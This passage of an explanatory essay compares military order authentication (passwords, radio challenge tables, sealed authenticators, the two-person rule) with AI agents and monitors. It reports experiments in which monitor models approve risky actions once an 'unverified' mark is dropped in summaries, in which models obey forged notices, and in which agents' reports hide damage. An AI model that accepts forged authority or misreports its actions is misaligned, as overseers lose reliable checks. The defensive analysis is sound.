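| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Removing the mark raised approval by 55 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and by 89 for Qwen2.5-14B. Both models treated a bare claim almost exactly like a verified one. Mistral-7B already approved everything that came with a claim, so removing the mark could not raise its approval rate.

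The size of these effects partly reflects how strongly the mark discourages approval. Qwen2.5-14B approved three-quarters of the actions when nobody claimed authorization, so the bare claim added only 22 points. The bare claim also doesn't name the planning agent as its source, so the word "unverified" may not account for the whole difference. Apart from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the monitors in the table are small or old by current standards, and larger models may do better.

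Hu then checked whether the mark disappears in ordinary use. Models asked to summarize a message dropped the warning's meaning in 10% to 13% of cases. Models asked to shorten it for storage in memory dropped it in 36% to 90%, depending on the model. Even without an attack, approval of risky actions rose from at most 5% to between 57% and 81% when a message passed through one summarizer and one memory step before reaching a monitor.

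The original mark was an imperfect safeguard, though, because with it in place the three monitors in this test also rejected between 47% and 100% of the harmless actions. After the relay, they rejected none. They had been responding to the warning without distinguishing dangerous requests from routine ones.

Orders that pass through several echelons (levels of military command) can change in the same way. Suppose a battalion clerk hears by telephone that division may want convoys on the northern road, and notes that this is unconfirmed. The message then appears in a brigade summary as division wanting the northern road, and in the convoy agent's memory as division having changed the route. If each of three summaries has a 12% chance of losing the caveat, there is a 68% chance that it survives all three. Adding a memory step with a 60% chance of losing it lowers this to 27%.

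This can also help a forger. The first agent may correctly mark the false order as unverified, and later agents may remove the mark just to be brief. The note can then be identical to one based on a confirmed order.

Better summaries help only partly. Hu replaced the summarizer with one that kept the warning's wording 98% of the time instead of 59%, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summaries often stated the authorization first and the caveat in a separate sentence at the end. Telling monitors to accept only verified authorization removed the effect in two Qwen models, but it increased the effect in a smaller one and made Llama-3.1-8B reject many legitimate requests. It also wouldn't stop a forger who writes "VERIFIED" in the message.

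Hu recommends storing the verification status as data attached to the claim it applies to, so that the monitor can read the status directly, but did not build such a system. Putting a status field in the text is not enough if a model later rewrites the text, because the model may drop the status. When the status was in a structured field, Qwen2.5-7B preserved it in more than 80% of its summaries and Llama-3.1-8B in only 10%. When the status was in ordinary prose, Llama preserved it every time and Qwen in at most a quarter of cases.

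## How do armed forces authenticate an order?

If a caller claiming to be division operations tells a brigade radio operator that the convoy must take a new route, the operator can ask for proof that only someone with the right secret can reliably supply. The operator doesn't have to judge whether the caller sounds genuine. Armed forces have many such procedures, from a sentry's password to the sealed codes that accompany nuclear orders. The lifetimes in the table are typical, but practice varies between forces.

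| Procedure | What the enemy lacks | Who holds it | How long it lasts | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry's password | A pair of secret words | Every soldier entitled to pass | About a day | The guard detains the person |
| Challenge and reply by radio | A secret table of answers | Every station on the network | A set period, often a day, with each entry used once | The operator challenges again, then ignores the caller and reports an intruder |
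| Call-back | The keys of a secure line, and control of the real number | Both headquarters | Until the line's keys change | The receiver has no confirmation and should not act |
| Digital signature | The sender's private key | The sender alone | A few years | Software warns the reader, who must confirm some other way |
| Sealed authenticator | Random symbols in a sealed packet | Sender and receiver, neither of whom has seen them | One message | The receiver rejects the order |

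### The sentry's password

*Countersigns and Parole Words*, a chapter of a US Army manual on guard duty, describes the simplest procedure. The highest headquarters in an area chooses two words, which together make up the countersign. The guard says the first word, called the challenge ("Rainbow" in the chapter's example), and the other person answers with the second, the password ("Archer"). The words should be hard for the enemy to pronounce, and the challenge should not suggest the password.

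The guard stops a group at a distance, has its leader come forward alone, and gives the challenge in a low voice so that nobody else hears. The check works in both directions. A soldier who doesn't recognize the challenge should not give the password, because the person asking may not be a real guard.

Even when someone gives the correct password, the guard must turn them away if they have no other identification, and must detain them if their authority is in reasonable doubt. Inspectors have a separate secret, the parole word. When an inspector says it, the guard replies with both halves of the countersign to show that the guard knows them. Disclosing the parole word or the countersign to an unauthorized person in wartime can carry the death penalty.

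These precautions make up for a weak secret. Many people know the words, and the right answer stays the same until headquarters changes it. An enemy who overhears one exchange can use the password at any post in the area. An enemy could also approach a guard, hear the challenge "Rainbow", slip away and use it on a returning patrol, which would answer "Archer". Anyone who learns a password in a language model's system message can likewise reuse it until someone changes it.

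### Challenge and reply by radio

An enemy can record an open radio channel, so a fixed password would be useless after its first use. Stations on a radio net, a group of radios that share a frequency, instead hold copies of a secret table. Suppose the brigade's operator receives an order and challenges the caller with the letters K and T. The caller reads back the letters printed at row K and column T. The next challenge uses a different entry, so a recording of this exchange does not help an impostor. The caller can also challenge the brigade, since an enemy might be posing as the receiving station.

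The station that receives the order must choose the challenge. If callers could choose their own, an impostor would pick one already sent over the air. Operators also treat a slow answer as suspicious, because an impostor without the table could pretend to be the brigade, pass the challenge to a genuine station and relay its answer, which takes time.

When the receiver cannot reply, for example because it is keeping radio silence, the sender can use transmission authentication, adding an unused entry from the table to the message without waiting for a challenge. This is quicker and reaches many stations at once, but it protects less against replay. A station that missed the original broadcast might accept a recording of it, unless the entry also depends on the time.

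With either method, the correct reply does not depend on the wording of the order. A correct reply shows that somebody on the channel has the table, and the operator assumes the same person gave the order. Encrypted radios reduce this problem because every transmission requires the key, although a captured radio may still contain the key.

The tables also have to reach every station without anyone copying them on the way. *Remembering the Lessons*, a National Security Agency article about communications in the Vietnam War, quotes Howard Barlow, who ran the agency's communications security for much of the war. Barlow compared the agency to a wholesaler that produced the codes, key lists and instructions, and the armed services' own cryptologic agencies to retailers that had full responsibility for securing their services' communications.

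### Calling back on a secure line

The clerk in the earlier example checked a payment order by telephoning the director on a known number. The US government has the same kind of check in its plan for taking control of civilian air traffic in an emergency. Under the federal regulation *Plan for the Emergency Security Control of Air Traffic (ESCAT)* (eCFR, 2006), certain military commanders can restrict or stop flights over large areas. The commander gives the order to the Federal Aviation Administration's command center over secure communications, and the center validates it by calling the commander back, also over secure communications.

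The center has to take the number from its own records, as with any second channel. The check fails if the enemy is inside the headquarters or controls the line. It also takes time and needs somebody to answer, so it would not suit a unit whose communications the enemy is jamming.

The plan deals with authorization separately, naming the commanders who may give the order for each region. Before giving it, a commander must consult the heads of the aviation and transportation security agencies and, if time allows, make every effort to get the defense secretary's approval. These rules restrict the commander, but they also help with authentication, because a genuine order should not come as a complete surprise to the agencies that receive it.

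Once the command center has validated the order, others may pass it on over ordinary, insecure lines. A regional controller therefore has weaker evidence than the center did and has to trust that the center checked the order.

An earlier version of the plan, which the Pentagon replaced in 2006, let regional air defense centers and air traffic centers put it into effect without authentication. The *Authentication* section in the Code of Federal Regulations was a single sentence stating this rule, and it gave no reason.

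### Signatures on official messages

For written messages, armed forces long relied on controls at each end of the network. The Department of the Army's *Record Communications and the Privacy Communications System* (1990) required a releasing officer to approve each message, check that it followed the commander's policies, and sign and date it before it went to the telecommunications center. Units had to file a signature card to collect messages from a center. The regulation also forbade soldiers and employees to knowingly send a forged message. The final reader usually saw only a printout and had to trust everyone who had handled it.

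A digital signature lets the reader check the message directly. The sender has two mathematically linked keys and uses the private one to produce a signature from the text of the message. Anyone can then check the signature with the public key, and changing a single character makes the check fail. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. US military staff carry their private keys on a chip in their identity cards.

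The main advantage is that being able to check a message no longer means being able to forge one. The textbook *Cryptography* contrasts signatures, which anyone can verify, with codes based on a shared key, which only the intended receiver can verify. According to Johansson's *Lecture 15*, from a course at Lund University, signatures also spare the parties from distributing a shared secret and prevent a sender from later denying having signed. Signatures are slower, however, and their security depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve.

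Simmons, in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, gives an example where this mattered. In the early 1970s, Sandia National Laboratories, where Simmons worked, was designing earthquake sensors to go inside the Soviet Union and detect secret nuclear tests. The United States needed to know that nobody had altered the data. The Soviet side wanted to read everything the sensors sent, to be sure that they sent only earthquake data.

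In 1972, Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise in which the sensor sent its data openly, followed by a short authenticator computed from all the data and a secret key. The United States would hand over the key afterward so the Soviet Union could confirm that the authenticator hid no message. But the United States needed the key to check the data, and anyone with the key could also forge data. If the United States had accused the Soviet Union of a test, the Soviet Union could have called the evidence fake, and the United States could not have proved otherwise to the United Nations. Digital signatures made a better design possible, in which the host country, the monitoring country and an arbiter each signed the data with their own private key.

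Simmons thought armies could usually do without this kind of proof, because commanders trust subordinates not to invent orders and subordinates trust commanders not to disown them. People investigating a disaster might be less willing to trust either side.

A valid signature does not show that an order is still in force. If an officer signs an order to move at 0500, the signature will still be valid next week. The officer therefore has to include a date, an expiry time or a serial number in the signed text, and the receiver has to check it. A thief with the officer's card and PIN can also produce valid signatures until someone reports the loss and the issuer revokes the card's certificate.

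### Emergency Action Messages and sealed authenticators

The strictest procedures protect nuclear orders. The order authorizing the use of US nuclear weapons arrives in an Emergency Action Message. DoD's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a Pentagon safety manual, describes several barriers that remain even if a crew believes a false message. Crews may have to keep essential parts of a weapon in separate secure storage until the message arrives. Some warheads have permissive action links, which are coded locks on the circuits that prepare the warhead to detonate. Intercontinental missiles cannot launch without a code. A forger would therefore have to deceive the crew and know the codes.

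The manual adds another check for American weapons that allied NATO units would deliver. NATO commanders send the order to the allied unit, and American commanders send one to the US troops who guard the weapons. The guards hand a weapon over only after valid orders have come through both chains of command, so a forger would have to break into both.

Nuclear forces authenticate these messages with sealed authenticators. Simmons describes how the US military commonly used such authenticators in the 1980s but does not discuss nuclear orders specifically.

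1. The National Security Agency produces a random string of symbols, seals copies in two matching packets and delivers one to the sender and one to the receiver.
2. To send an order, the sender opens the packet, adds the symbols to the end of the order and encrypts the whole text with a separate secret key.
3. The receiver decrypts the message and opens the matching packet.
4. If the symbols match, the receiver accepts the order. Otherwise the receiver rejects it.

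Even the rightful holders do not know the symbols before they need them. The packets show if anyone has opened them, so an intact packet is good evidence that its holder did not send the order. Anyone who had read the symbols and also had the encryption key could authenticate any order. Both packets therefore have to stay under the control of two people, during delivery and in the field, which limits where armed forces can use them.

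The encryption is essential because the symbols don't depend on the order's content. If the sender transmitted them unencrypted, an enemy who intercepted the message could attach them to a different order. Encryption mixes the symbols into the whole text so that nobody without the key can separate them. This method therefore can't authenticate an order without also keeping it secret.

Simmons describes how the US Federal Reserve avoided this problem when authenticating electronic transfers. It computed a 64-bit authenticator from the full text of the transfer, a secret key and a secret starting value that changed daily. An authenticator taken from one transfer is no more likely than a guess to be valid for another, so the text can be sent unencrypted. The Soviet sensors worked similarly.

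### How small can the chance of a forgery be?

A forger who lacks the secret can still guess. The mathematical theory of authentication codes gives the lowest probability of a successful forgery that any procedure can guarantee.

Gilbert, MacWilliams and Sloane (1974), in *Codes Which Detect Deception*, introduced the subject with a story about a dishonest casino manager who under-reports slot-machine income and keeps the difference. The owner fits each machine with a device that encodes the day's takings with a secret key, and the manager mails the encoded figure to the owner. The manager knows the true takings, the method and the encoded figure, but not the key, and tries to replace the figure with one that the owner will accept.

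Simmons (1985), in *Authentication Theory/Coding Theory*, treated authentication as a game between an enemy and the two people who share the key. The enemy knows everything about the system except the key and can attack in two ways. In impersonation, the enemy sends a message when the real sender has sent nothing. In substitution, the enemy intercepts a genuine message and replaces it with one that has a different meaning.

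The limit on impersonation comes from counting. Let *S* be the number of possible orders and *M* the number of possible messages, including invalid ones. Whatever the key, each order needs at least one message of its own, or the receiver could not tell which order the sender meant. At least *S* of the *M* messages are therefore valid. An enemy who picks a message at random succeeds with probability *S*/*M* or more, so the best attack satisfies

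*P*(impersonation) ≥ *S*/*M*

Suppose division headquarters can send the convoy one of four orders (go, wait, turn back or change route), followed by two letters as an authenticator. There are 26 × 26 = 676 pairs of letters, and so 4 × 676 = 2,704 possible messages. The chance of a successful forgery is at least 4/2,704, or 1 in 676, which is the chance of guessing both letters. Each further letter would divide this minimum by 26.

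The formula gives an attacker's minimum chance of success, and a bad procedure makes the actual chance higher. If division used the same two letters every day, *S*/*M* would still be 1 in 676, but an eavesdropper would succeed every time. Protection against substitution depends on having enough keys.

Simmons illustrates this with the smallest possible case. A sender transmits "buy" or "sell" and adds "Hi" or "Lo" to authenticate it. The sender and receiver secretly choose one of four keys by tossing a coin twice.

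| Key | Valid message for "buy" | Valid message for "sell" |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | Buy-Hi | Sell-Hi |
| Heads, tails | Buy-Hi | Sell-Lo |
| Tails, heads | Buy-Lo | Sell-Hi |
| Tails, tails | Buy-Lo | Sell-Lo |

An enemy who has seen no message has an even chance of choosing a valid one. An enemy who intercepts "Buy-Hi" knows that the key is one of the first two, but one of them requires "Sell-Hi" and the other "Sell-Lo", so the chance of a successful substitution is still one half. If the table had only its first and last keys, an enemy who saw "Buy-Hi" would know that "Sell-Hi" was valid.

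The same reasoning applies to the convoy. Before the enemy has seen any message, all 676 authenticators for an order should be equally likely, so the keys must fall into 676 groups, one for each authenticator. Once the enemy sees "wait" with its two letters, only one group remains possible. To keep the enemy's chance of forging "change route" no better than 1 in 676, that group must contain at least one key for each of the 676 possible authenticators of the new order. Division therefore needs at least 676² = 456,976 keys, the number of possible four-letter strings, so a two-letter authenticator requires a secret key at least four letters long.

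In general, if there are *K* keys, the enemy's chance of success with the better of the two attacks is at least 1/√*K*. Simmons credits this result to Gilbert, MacWilliams and Sloane.

Johansson describes a code that reaches the limit. It is easiest to follow with a prime number of authenticators, so this example uses 677, numbered from 0 to 676. The key is a pair of secret numbers in that range, *a* and *b*. The authenticator for order number *s* is the remainder when *a* + *s* × *b* is divided by 677. If *a* is 100 and *b* is 250, the sum for order 3 is 850, so the authenticator is 173.

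An enemy who intercepts "order 3, 173" cannot work out the key. Each value of *b* goes with exactly one value of *a*, so 677 keys remain possible, and each gives a different authenticator for order 2. The enemy can only guess that authenticator, with a 1 in 677 chance of being right, and a faster computer would not help.

This protection lasts for one message. If division used the same key to send order 1, its authenticator would be 350. The enemy would then have two equations in two unknowns and could solve them for *a* and *b* and authenticate any order. Radio table entries and sealed packets are also used only once, because an enemy who has seen one already knows the answer.

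In theory, short lists of orders are also easier to protect than free text. Johansson shows that a code can reach the square-root limit only if the number of orders is at most √*K* + 1, which is 678 in this example. A related code can protect longer texts with the same two secret numbers by cutting the text into pieces, but the chance of a successful substitution grows with the number of pieces. With twenty pieces, it would be as high as 20 in 677, or about 1 in 34. Longer authenticators and keys would reduce that chance.

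Because such codes use up so much secret key, most practical systems accept a weaker guarantee, which relies on the enemy being unable to do an enormous calculation. Simmons's example is a message encrypted with DES, then the US government's standard cipher, which had 2⁵⁶ keys. In theory, the chance of deception was at least 2⁻²⁸, or about four in a billion. Simmons put it eight or nine orders of magnitude lower in practice, because nobody could then search all the keys. Computers now can, and modern ciphers have much longer keys.

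None of these limits covers replay. The theory defines substitution as sending a different message, so an exact copy of a genuine message does not count as a forgery and will pass the check. The receiver has to catch the copy by looking at the time, a serial number or a list of used authenticators.

### Operation Corona

Military authentication has seldom failed because of a lucky guess. In 1943, German controllers on the ground directed night fighters to British bombers by radio. During a raid on Kassel on the night of October 22, the pilots began to hear a second controller, part of a British operation code-named Corona. The voice belonged to a fluent German speaker in England who could mimic the real controllers, according to the British Air Ministry's account, reported in The War Illustrated's *Now It Can Be Told!* (1946). According to Rugby Radio Station's *Top Secret*, a history of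 one of the transmitting stations, the British noted the frequency the Germans were using and transmitted on it with enough power to seem like the pilots' own controllers.

West, who served in the British radio listening service, recalls the work in *RAF Bomber Command, "Y" Service (B.26 Group)*. The false controllers reported fog to make pilots land, gave orders that contradicted the real ones and sometimes read poetry. When a real controller warned pilots about the impostor, the impostor called him an Englishman and told the pilots to ignore him. The real controller lost his temper and swore, and the impostor announced that the Englishman was now swearing.

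The pilots heard two voices, each accusing the other of being false, and neither account mentions a code that could have shown which was real. The Germans wrongly believed that the false orders came from German speakers aboard the bombers. West recalls that they switched to women controllers, whose voices they thought the British could not copy because the RAF would not send women on raids over Germany. The British had expected this and had German-speaking women ready.

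A woman's voice could authenticate an order only as long as the enemy had no woman to imitate it. Language models make a similar mistake when they identify a user by writing style. How much damage Corona did is less clear. Both accounts are British, and neither gives the number of fighters misdirected. The Air Ministry may have exaggerated the chaos its operation caused in the German defenses. But the impostor could be useful without being believed, since pilots who doubted every voice would also have been slower to obey the real one.

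### False voices in Vietnam

American forces in Vietnam had authentication procedures but did not always follow them. On January 5, 1964, someone speaking fluent English guided a helicopter toward a landing zone, using a proper call sign obtained from intercepted American messages. The crew discovered the trap when the enemy opened fire, and the helicopter escaped with 25 bullet holes. Nobody had used an authentication procedure, and the call sign was no substitute for one because anyone listening could learn it.

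According to a declassified official history quoted in *NSA Releases History of American SIGINT and the Vietnam War* (Aftergood, 2008), communist forces used Allied radio nets several times to call in artillery or air strikes on American units. The quoted passage does not show whether the stations that received these requests had asked for authentication.

Underestimating the enemy probably contributed. According to HistoryNet, senior American commanders did not think their opponents were sophisticated enough to intercept and use radio traffic. When intelligence officers gave General Creighton Abrams, the American commander in Vietnam, proof in early 1970 that they were doing so, he replied, "They are reading our mail, and it has to stop!"

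Armed forces sometimes had good reason to keep procedures simple. Rescue helicopters kept the same call signs and routines, which made them easier to imitate but also meant that everyone knew how to call for help, and this saved many lives. A stricter check would have stopped some impostors, but also some wounded soldiers who had lost their code tables.

Authentication might not have helped against a Viet Cong attack on the American air base in Da Nang. NSA (2014), a short historical note, describes how the attackers captured a guard post and used its communications equipment to send the American guard force to the opposite side of the base from the real target. The attack caused millions of dollars in damage. The call came from a genuine guard post on genuine equipment, and if the guards had kept a code table there, the attackers might have captured that too. A key proves only that the sender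 has it, so armed forces change keys often and try to cancel captured ones quickly, but neither measure helps in the minutes between a capture and its discovery.

At Pleiku, another American base, the Viet Cong imitated the voice of a guard sergeant with a Hispanic accent. The caller told soldiers in the bunkers that hot food was coming and asked how many of them were in each. Something went wrong with the communication, and the Americans recognized the deception. The caller needed only a sergeant's rank. He gave no order, so a procedure that required authentication only for orders would not have covered his question.

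### When the sender is genuine

An authentic order can also be wrong. The air traffic plan guards against one version of this problem, in which a center mistakes a test for a real order. The military must test the plan at least once a year, and because the test message comes from the right commander and goes to the right center, it could pass the same authentication check as a real order to clear the skies. The sample wording in eCFR therefore begins and ends with "exercise" repeated three times, and tells the center to simulate the restrictions. The military must also give the civilian agencies at least 30 days' notice, and nobody may broadcast the test on the frequencies that pilots use.

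These precautions deal with a mistake that the planners foresaw, but other mistakes are harder to catch. If an officer in division operations misreads a map and sends the convoy down a mined road, the order will carry the correct two letters, and a call-back will reach the same officer, who will confirm it.

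## What does the two-person rule protect against?

Before the convoy leaves, a second officer with a better map might notice that the new road is mined. Most orders don't get this check, but US rules forbid anyone to act alone when nuclear weapons or certain other critical equipment are involved.

### What the rule requires

The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* aims to prevent any lone individual from having unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive or other crucial asset. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. They must know the task well enough to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures.

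The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) has more detailed rules. Units mark off "no-lone zones", where nobody may work alone. Every team member must pass a reliability screening and must immediately stop a wrong act. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if that person does nothing. Partners may briefly lose sight of each other if neither could do any harm while unobserved.

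Some rules restrict who can be paired with whom. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team, and the guard who controls entry to a zone cannot team up with someone inside it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) also bars anyone with access to information about how someone might bypass a weapon's protections. These restrictions probably exist because a second person adds little if both have the same weakness, or if one knows how to get around the other.

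### Missile crews and submarines

The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how a two-person crew would have launched Minuteman missiles during the Cold War. When a coded message came over a speaker, the officers would verify that it was authentic and each take a key from a safe. The commander would call out the codes and the deputy would repeat them. They then had to turn their keys in unison, and the switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. The missiles would still not launch without a second "vote" from another launch center or an airborne command center.

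Wiese writes in the Air Force article *The myth of the big red button* that today's Minuteman III also needs votes from two crews to launch. This prevents a rogue crew from launching by itself. Other crews can also override one that tries to block an authorized launch.

A submarine at sea has no neighboring crew that must also agree to a launch. Instead, the steps of a launch are divided among several officers. In a drill that PBS NewsHour watched aboard the USS *Pennsylvania*, the weapons officer held the firing trigger. This division protects against one officer acting alone, but not against a whole crew acting together. In 1992, a federal commission recommended a device that would make the missiles unusable without a message from outside the submarine, and the new system was fully in place by October 1997.

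These arrangements may have had gaps. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) reports that Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer in the 1970s, worked out how to launch at least 150 missiles without authorization. The article doesn't explain his method, so the claim is hard to assess, and it concerns equipment from half a century ago. The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it won't happen.

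### Insiders, mistakes and forged orders

The rule can protect against three different dangers, and each requires something different from the second person.

| Danger | What the second person needs | What defeats the check |
|---|---|---|
| An insider acts alone | A key or switch that the insider cannot reach | The two people conspire, or the insider finds a way around the second key |
| Someone makes an honest mistake | Knowledge of the task and a clear view of it | Both people have the same wrong map or the same bad training |
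| A receiver accepts a forged order | Evidence that arrived by another route | Both people rely on the same forged message |

The two-person rule protects well against a lone insider in a missile crew, but less well against a forged order. Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017) explains that each officer decodes the launch order and the two compare their results. This catches a misreading by either officer. But both officers decode the same message, so a forger who had obtained the right codes would deceive them both.

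American weapons go to allied NATO units only after valid orders arrive through two chains of command. This protects against a spoofed order better than the two-person rule does, because the second order arrives by another route. The Department of Defense manual allows people to deviate from most safety rules in an emergency, but even then the weapons must stay in US custody until a valid order arrives.

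### Hering's question

All these checks apply to the people who carry out an order, but the president doesn't need a second person's agreement to give one. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president may ask for advice, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule a launch order. The president proves his identity to the Pentagon with codes, reportedly printed on a card known as the "biscuit". William Perry, a former defense secretary, told Radiolab that a president could go ahead even if everyone in the room thought it was a bad idea.

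In 1973, when Richard Nixon was president, Major Harold Hering was training to be a missile launch officer after a career flying rescue helicopters. He was satisfied with the checks on launch crews, but the course did not mention any on the president. He asked his instructor about this, and the instructor told him to put the question in writing. According to Slate's summary, Hering wanted to know how a crew member could tell that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president.

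The Air Force pulled Hering out of training about six days before graduation and told him he had no need to know. After two years of appeals, he had to leave the service and became a truck driver.

People still disagree about what Hering was asking for. General Russell Dougherty, who led Strategic Air Command, wrote that Hering had promised to turn his key only if he personally thought the order was legal, necessary and moral. Hering told Radiolab that this was false and that he would have obeyed, but with a conflict of conscience. He said he only wanted to know that somebody could check the president. Dougherty's version would give every launch officer a veto, which a check on the president would not require.

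Authentication cannot show whether the president is sane or has good reasons for an order. The codes show that the order came from the president, but a deranged president has the same codes as a sane one, so the crew would receive the same message either way. Requiring more than two launch officers would not help, because they would all see that same message. Only someone who could observe the president or who knew the reasons for the order could make the check. James Schlesinger, Nixon's defense secretary, reportedly tried to arrange such a check informally by telling subordinates to consult him before carrying out unusual orders from the president.

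The main argument for leaving the decision to one person is speed. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts estimate a president would have less than ten minutes to decide before incoming missiles struck. Sonya McMullen, a former launch officer, argued on Radiolab that deterrence fails if an enemy doubts that the United States would respond. Both arguments are weaker for a first strike, because there may be time to consult. Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey have proposed requiring a declaration of war from Congress before a nuclear first strike.

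### How much does a second checker add?

Suppose an order goes through only if two people check and accept it, and each accepts a forged order with probability 0.1. If their mistakes are independent, meaning that one person's mistake does not make the other's more likely, both accept a forgery with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

Two people with the same training and the same message will often make the same mistakes. If *a* is the probability that each accepts a forgery and *r* is the correlation between their decisions, then

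*P*(both accept) = *a*² + *r* × *a*(1 − *a*)

The correlation is 0 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if they always make the same ones. With *a* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, the chance that a forgery gets past both checkers is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. The second checker stops only 45% of the forgeries that got past the first, compared with 90% if their mistakes were independent.

Adding a second checker also blocks more genuine orders. If each checker wrongly refuses 5% of genuine orders and their mistakes are independent, both accept one with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the pair blocks 9.75%. The table assumes that both kinds of mistake have the same correlation.

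| Correlation | Forgeries that both accept | Genuine orders that the pair blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9.75% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 5% |

In the earlier example of 10,000 orders, 100 of them forged, one checker lets through ten forgeries and blocks 495 genuine orders. An independent second checker stops nine more forgeries but blocks about 470 more genuine orders, or about 52 for each extra forgery stopped. That trade-off may be reasonable for a missile launch, but it might not be acceptable to a brigade that needs fuel by dawn.

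One way to reject fewer genuine orders is to use three checkers and require at least two to accept. If their mistakes are independent, only 2.8% of forgeries get through and 0.7% of genuine orders fail, both lower than with a single checker. The Minuteman system similarly requires two votes without letting one crew block a launch.

### Pairing one model with another

A developer might use a second copy of the convoy agent's model to approve each change of route. The two copies have the same weights, so they compute the same probabilities from the same text, and their answers can differ only because words are chosen at random. If the model always accepts one of ten forgeries and always rejects the other nine, requiring both copies to approve still lets that one through, because their errors have a correlation of 1.

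In Leong's main experiment, 40 of the 45 models either nearly always obeyed the forged notice or never did, which suggests that many models are almost this consistent. A second copy could still help if it received different evidence, such as division's own log of orders, but a single copy with that evidence might do just as well.

Using two different models is better, but they still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, despite having no announced connection. These were extreme cases, but more accurate models generally had more correlated errors. A developer who picks the two most accurate models may therefore get less independence than expected.

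More recent models have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weak models outvoting a strong one probably doesn't explain this result alone, because 15 independent models that were each right only 70% of the time would have a correct majority about 95% of the time.

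*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models consistently gave some of the same wrong answers to difficult science questions. All four models got six of the 46 questions wrong. The sample is small, and not all of the overlap was statistically significant.

Agreement on wrong answers can make a pair of models look worse than it is, because it leaves out cases in which only one model is wrong and the other could correct it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) includes these cases by taking all trials in which at least one model is wrong and calculating the share in which both give the same wrong answer. For the two checkers in the example above, this share would be about 5% if their mistakes were independent and about 38% if the correlation were 0.5.

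None of these studies tested forged orders, and the evidence from actual attacks is mixed. The best of the emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian developed against Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually deceived other companies' models too. But GPT-5.4 always obeyed Leong's forged notice and GPT-5.5 never did, so requiring both to approve would have stopped that attack. Whether a second model helps depends on the forgery, and an attacker who knows which two models are in use can look for a forgery that deceives both.

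### Pairing a person with a model

A person is less likely than a second model to be fooled by text that imitates a role label, and can phone division operations to check. But people who approve many harmless requests in a row tend to stop reading them.

A good model can make this worse. Suppose the model checks the 10,000 orders first, with the same error rates as before. It passes ten forgeries and 9,405 genuine orders to the human reviewer, so about one order in 940 is forged. At twenty orders a day, the reviewer receives a forgery about once every seven weeks. If the reviewer reads every order carefully and catches 90% of forgeries, one of the ten gets through. If the reviewer reads only one order in five and approves the rest by habit, about eight get through. A better model would make forgeries even rarer, giving the reviewer even less reason to stay alert.

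A careful reviewer can also be misled if they rely on the model's account of the order. Hu's and Leong's tests showed that summaries can lose the word "unverified" and that agents' reports can hide damage. A reviewer who reads only such a report is likely to repeat the model's mistake. To meet the Pentagon's requirement that each person be able to detect a wrong act, the reviewer would need to see the original order, how it arrived and what the agent is about to do.

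A brigade could ask for human approval only when an action would be dangerous or hard to reverse, which would give the reviewer more time for each request. It could also add known forgeries to the queue and count how many the reviewer catches. This would measure the reviewer's attention and make forgeries common enough to be worth looking for.

The reviewer must also be free to refuse. A careful reviewer who wrongly refuses 5% of genuine orders would stop about 470 of them along with nine forgeries, so about 98% of the refusals would be mistakes. A commander who sees only the delayed convoys might soon pressure the reviewer to approve everything.

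## How far can training make a model resist false authority?

Human reviewers would have fewer false orders to catch if the convoy agent rejected them itself. Developers have made progress, and many recent models ignore a simple claim of rank that would have worked on earlier ones.

### What a model can notice and a code check cannot

A code check gives the same result whatever the order says. If an intruder captures a code table, or an officer misreads a grid square, an order to park thirty fuel trucks in a river will still pass the check. A model could stop it, because it has the map, the trucks' range and the brigade's purpose in its input and can notice that the route crosses no bridge, or that the order names a unit that left the area last month. It can also apply this judgment to radio transcripts and forwarded emails that carry no code.

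OpenAI's published rules allow this. The 2025 *Model Spec* lets a model set aside an instruction from a properly ranked source if the model suspects the instruction is a mistake. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 edition has the model consider other evidence about what the source wants, and check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection. The model may warn users that they are making a bad decision, but it should not substitute its judgment for theirs. An agent that followed these rules would question the order to drive into the river before acting on it.

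Judgment of this kind works best against honest mistakes and careless forgeries, since a competent forger will ask for something sensible.

### What developers tell models about unproven claims

Many false claims of authority include an argument about the rules, for example that headquarters has suspended a restriction. OpenAI's 2025 edition says that lower-level content should not influence the model's "interpretation of higher-level principles". A line in a supply request should therefore not change how the agent interprets its developer's list of approved routes.

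According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 edition also has a root-level rule that requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real "unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. An intruder should therefore gain nothing by labelling a false movement order an exercise. However, to apply the exception, the model still has to determine who gave the explicit instruction. The same revision moved a broader rule about controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now waive it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but also reports an assessment by Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do. If that assessment is wrong, the change gives attackers another reason to impersonate the user.

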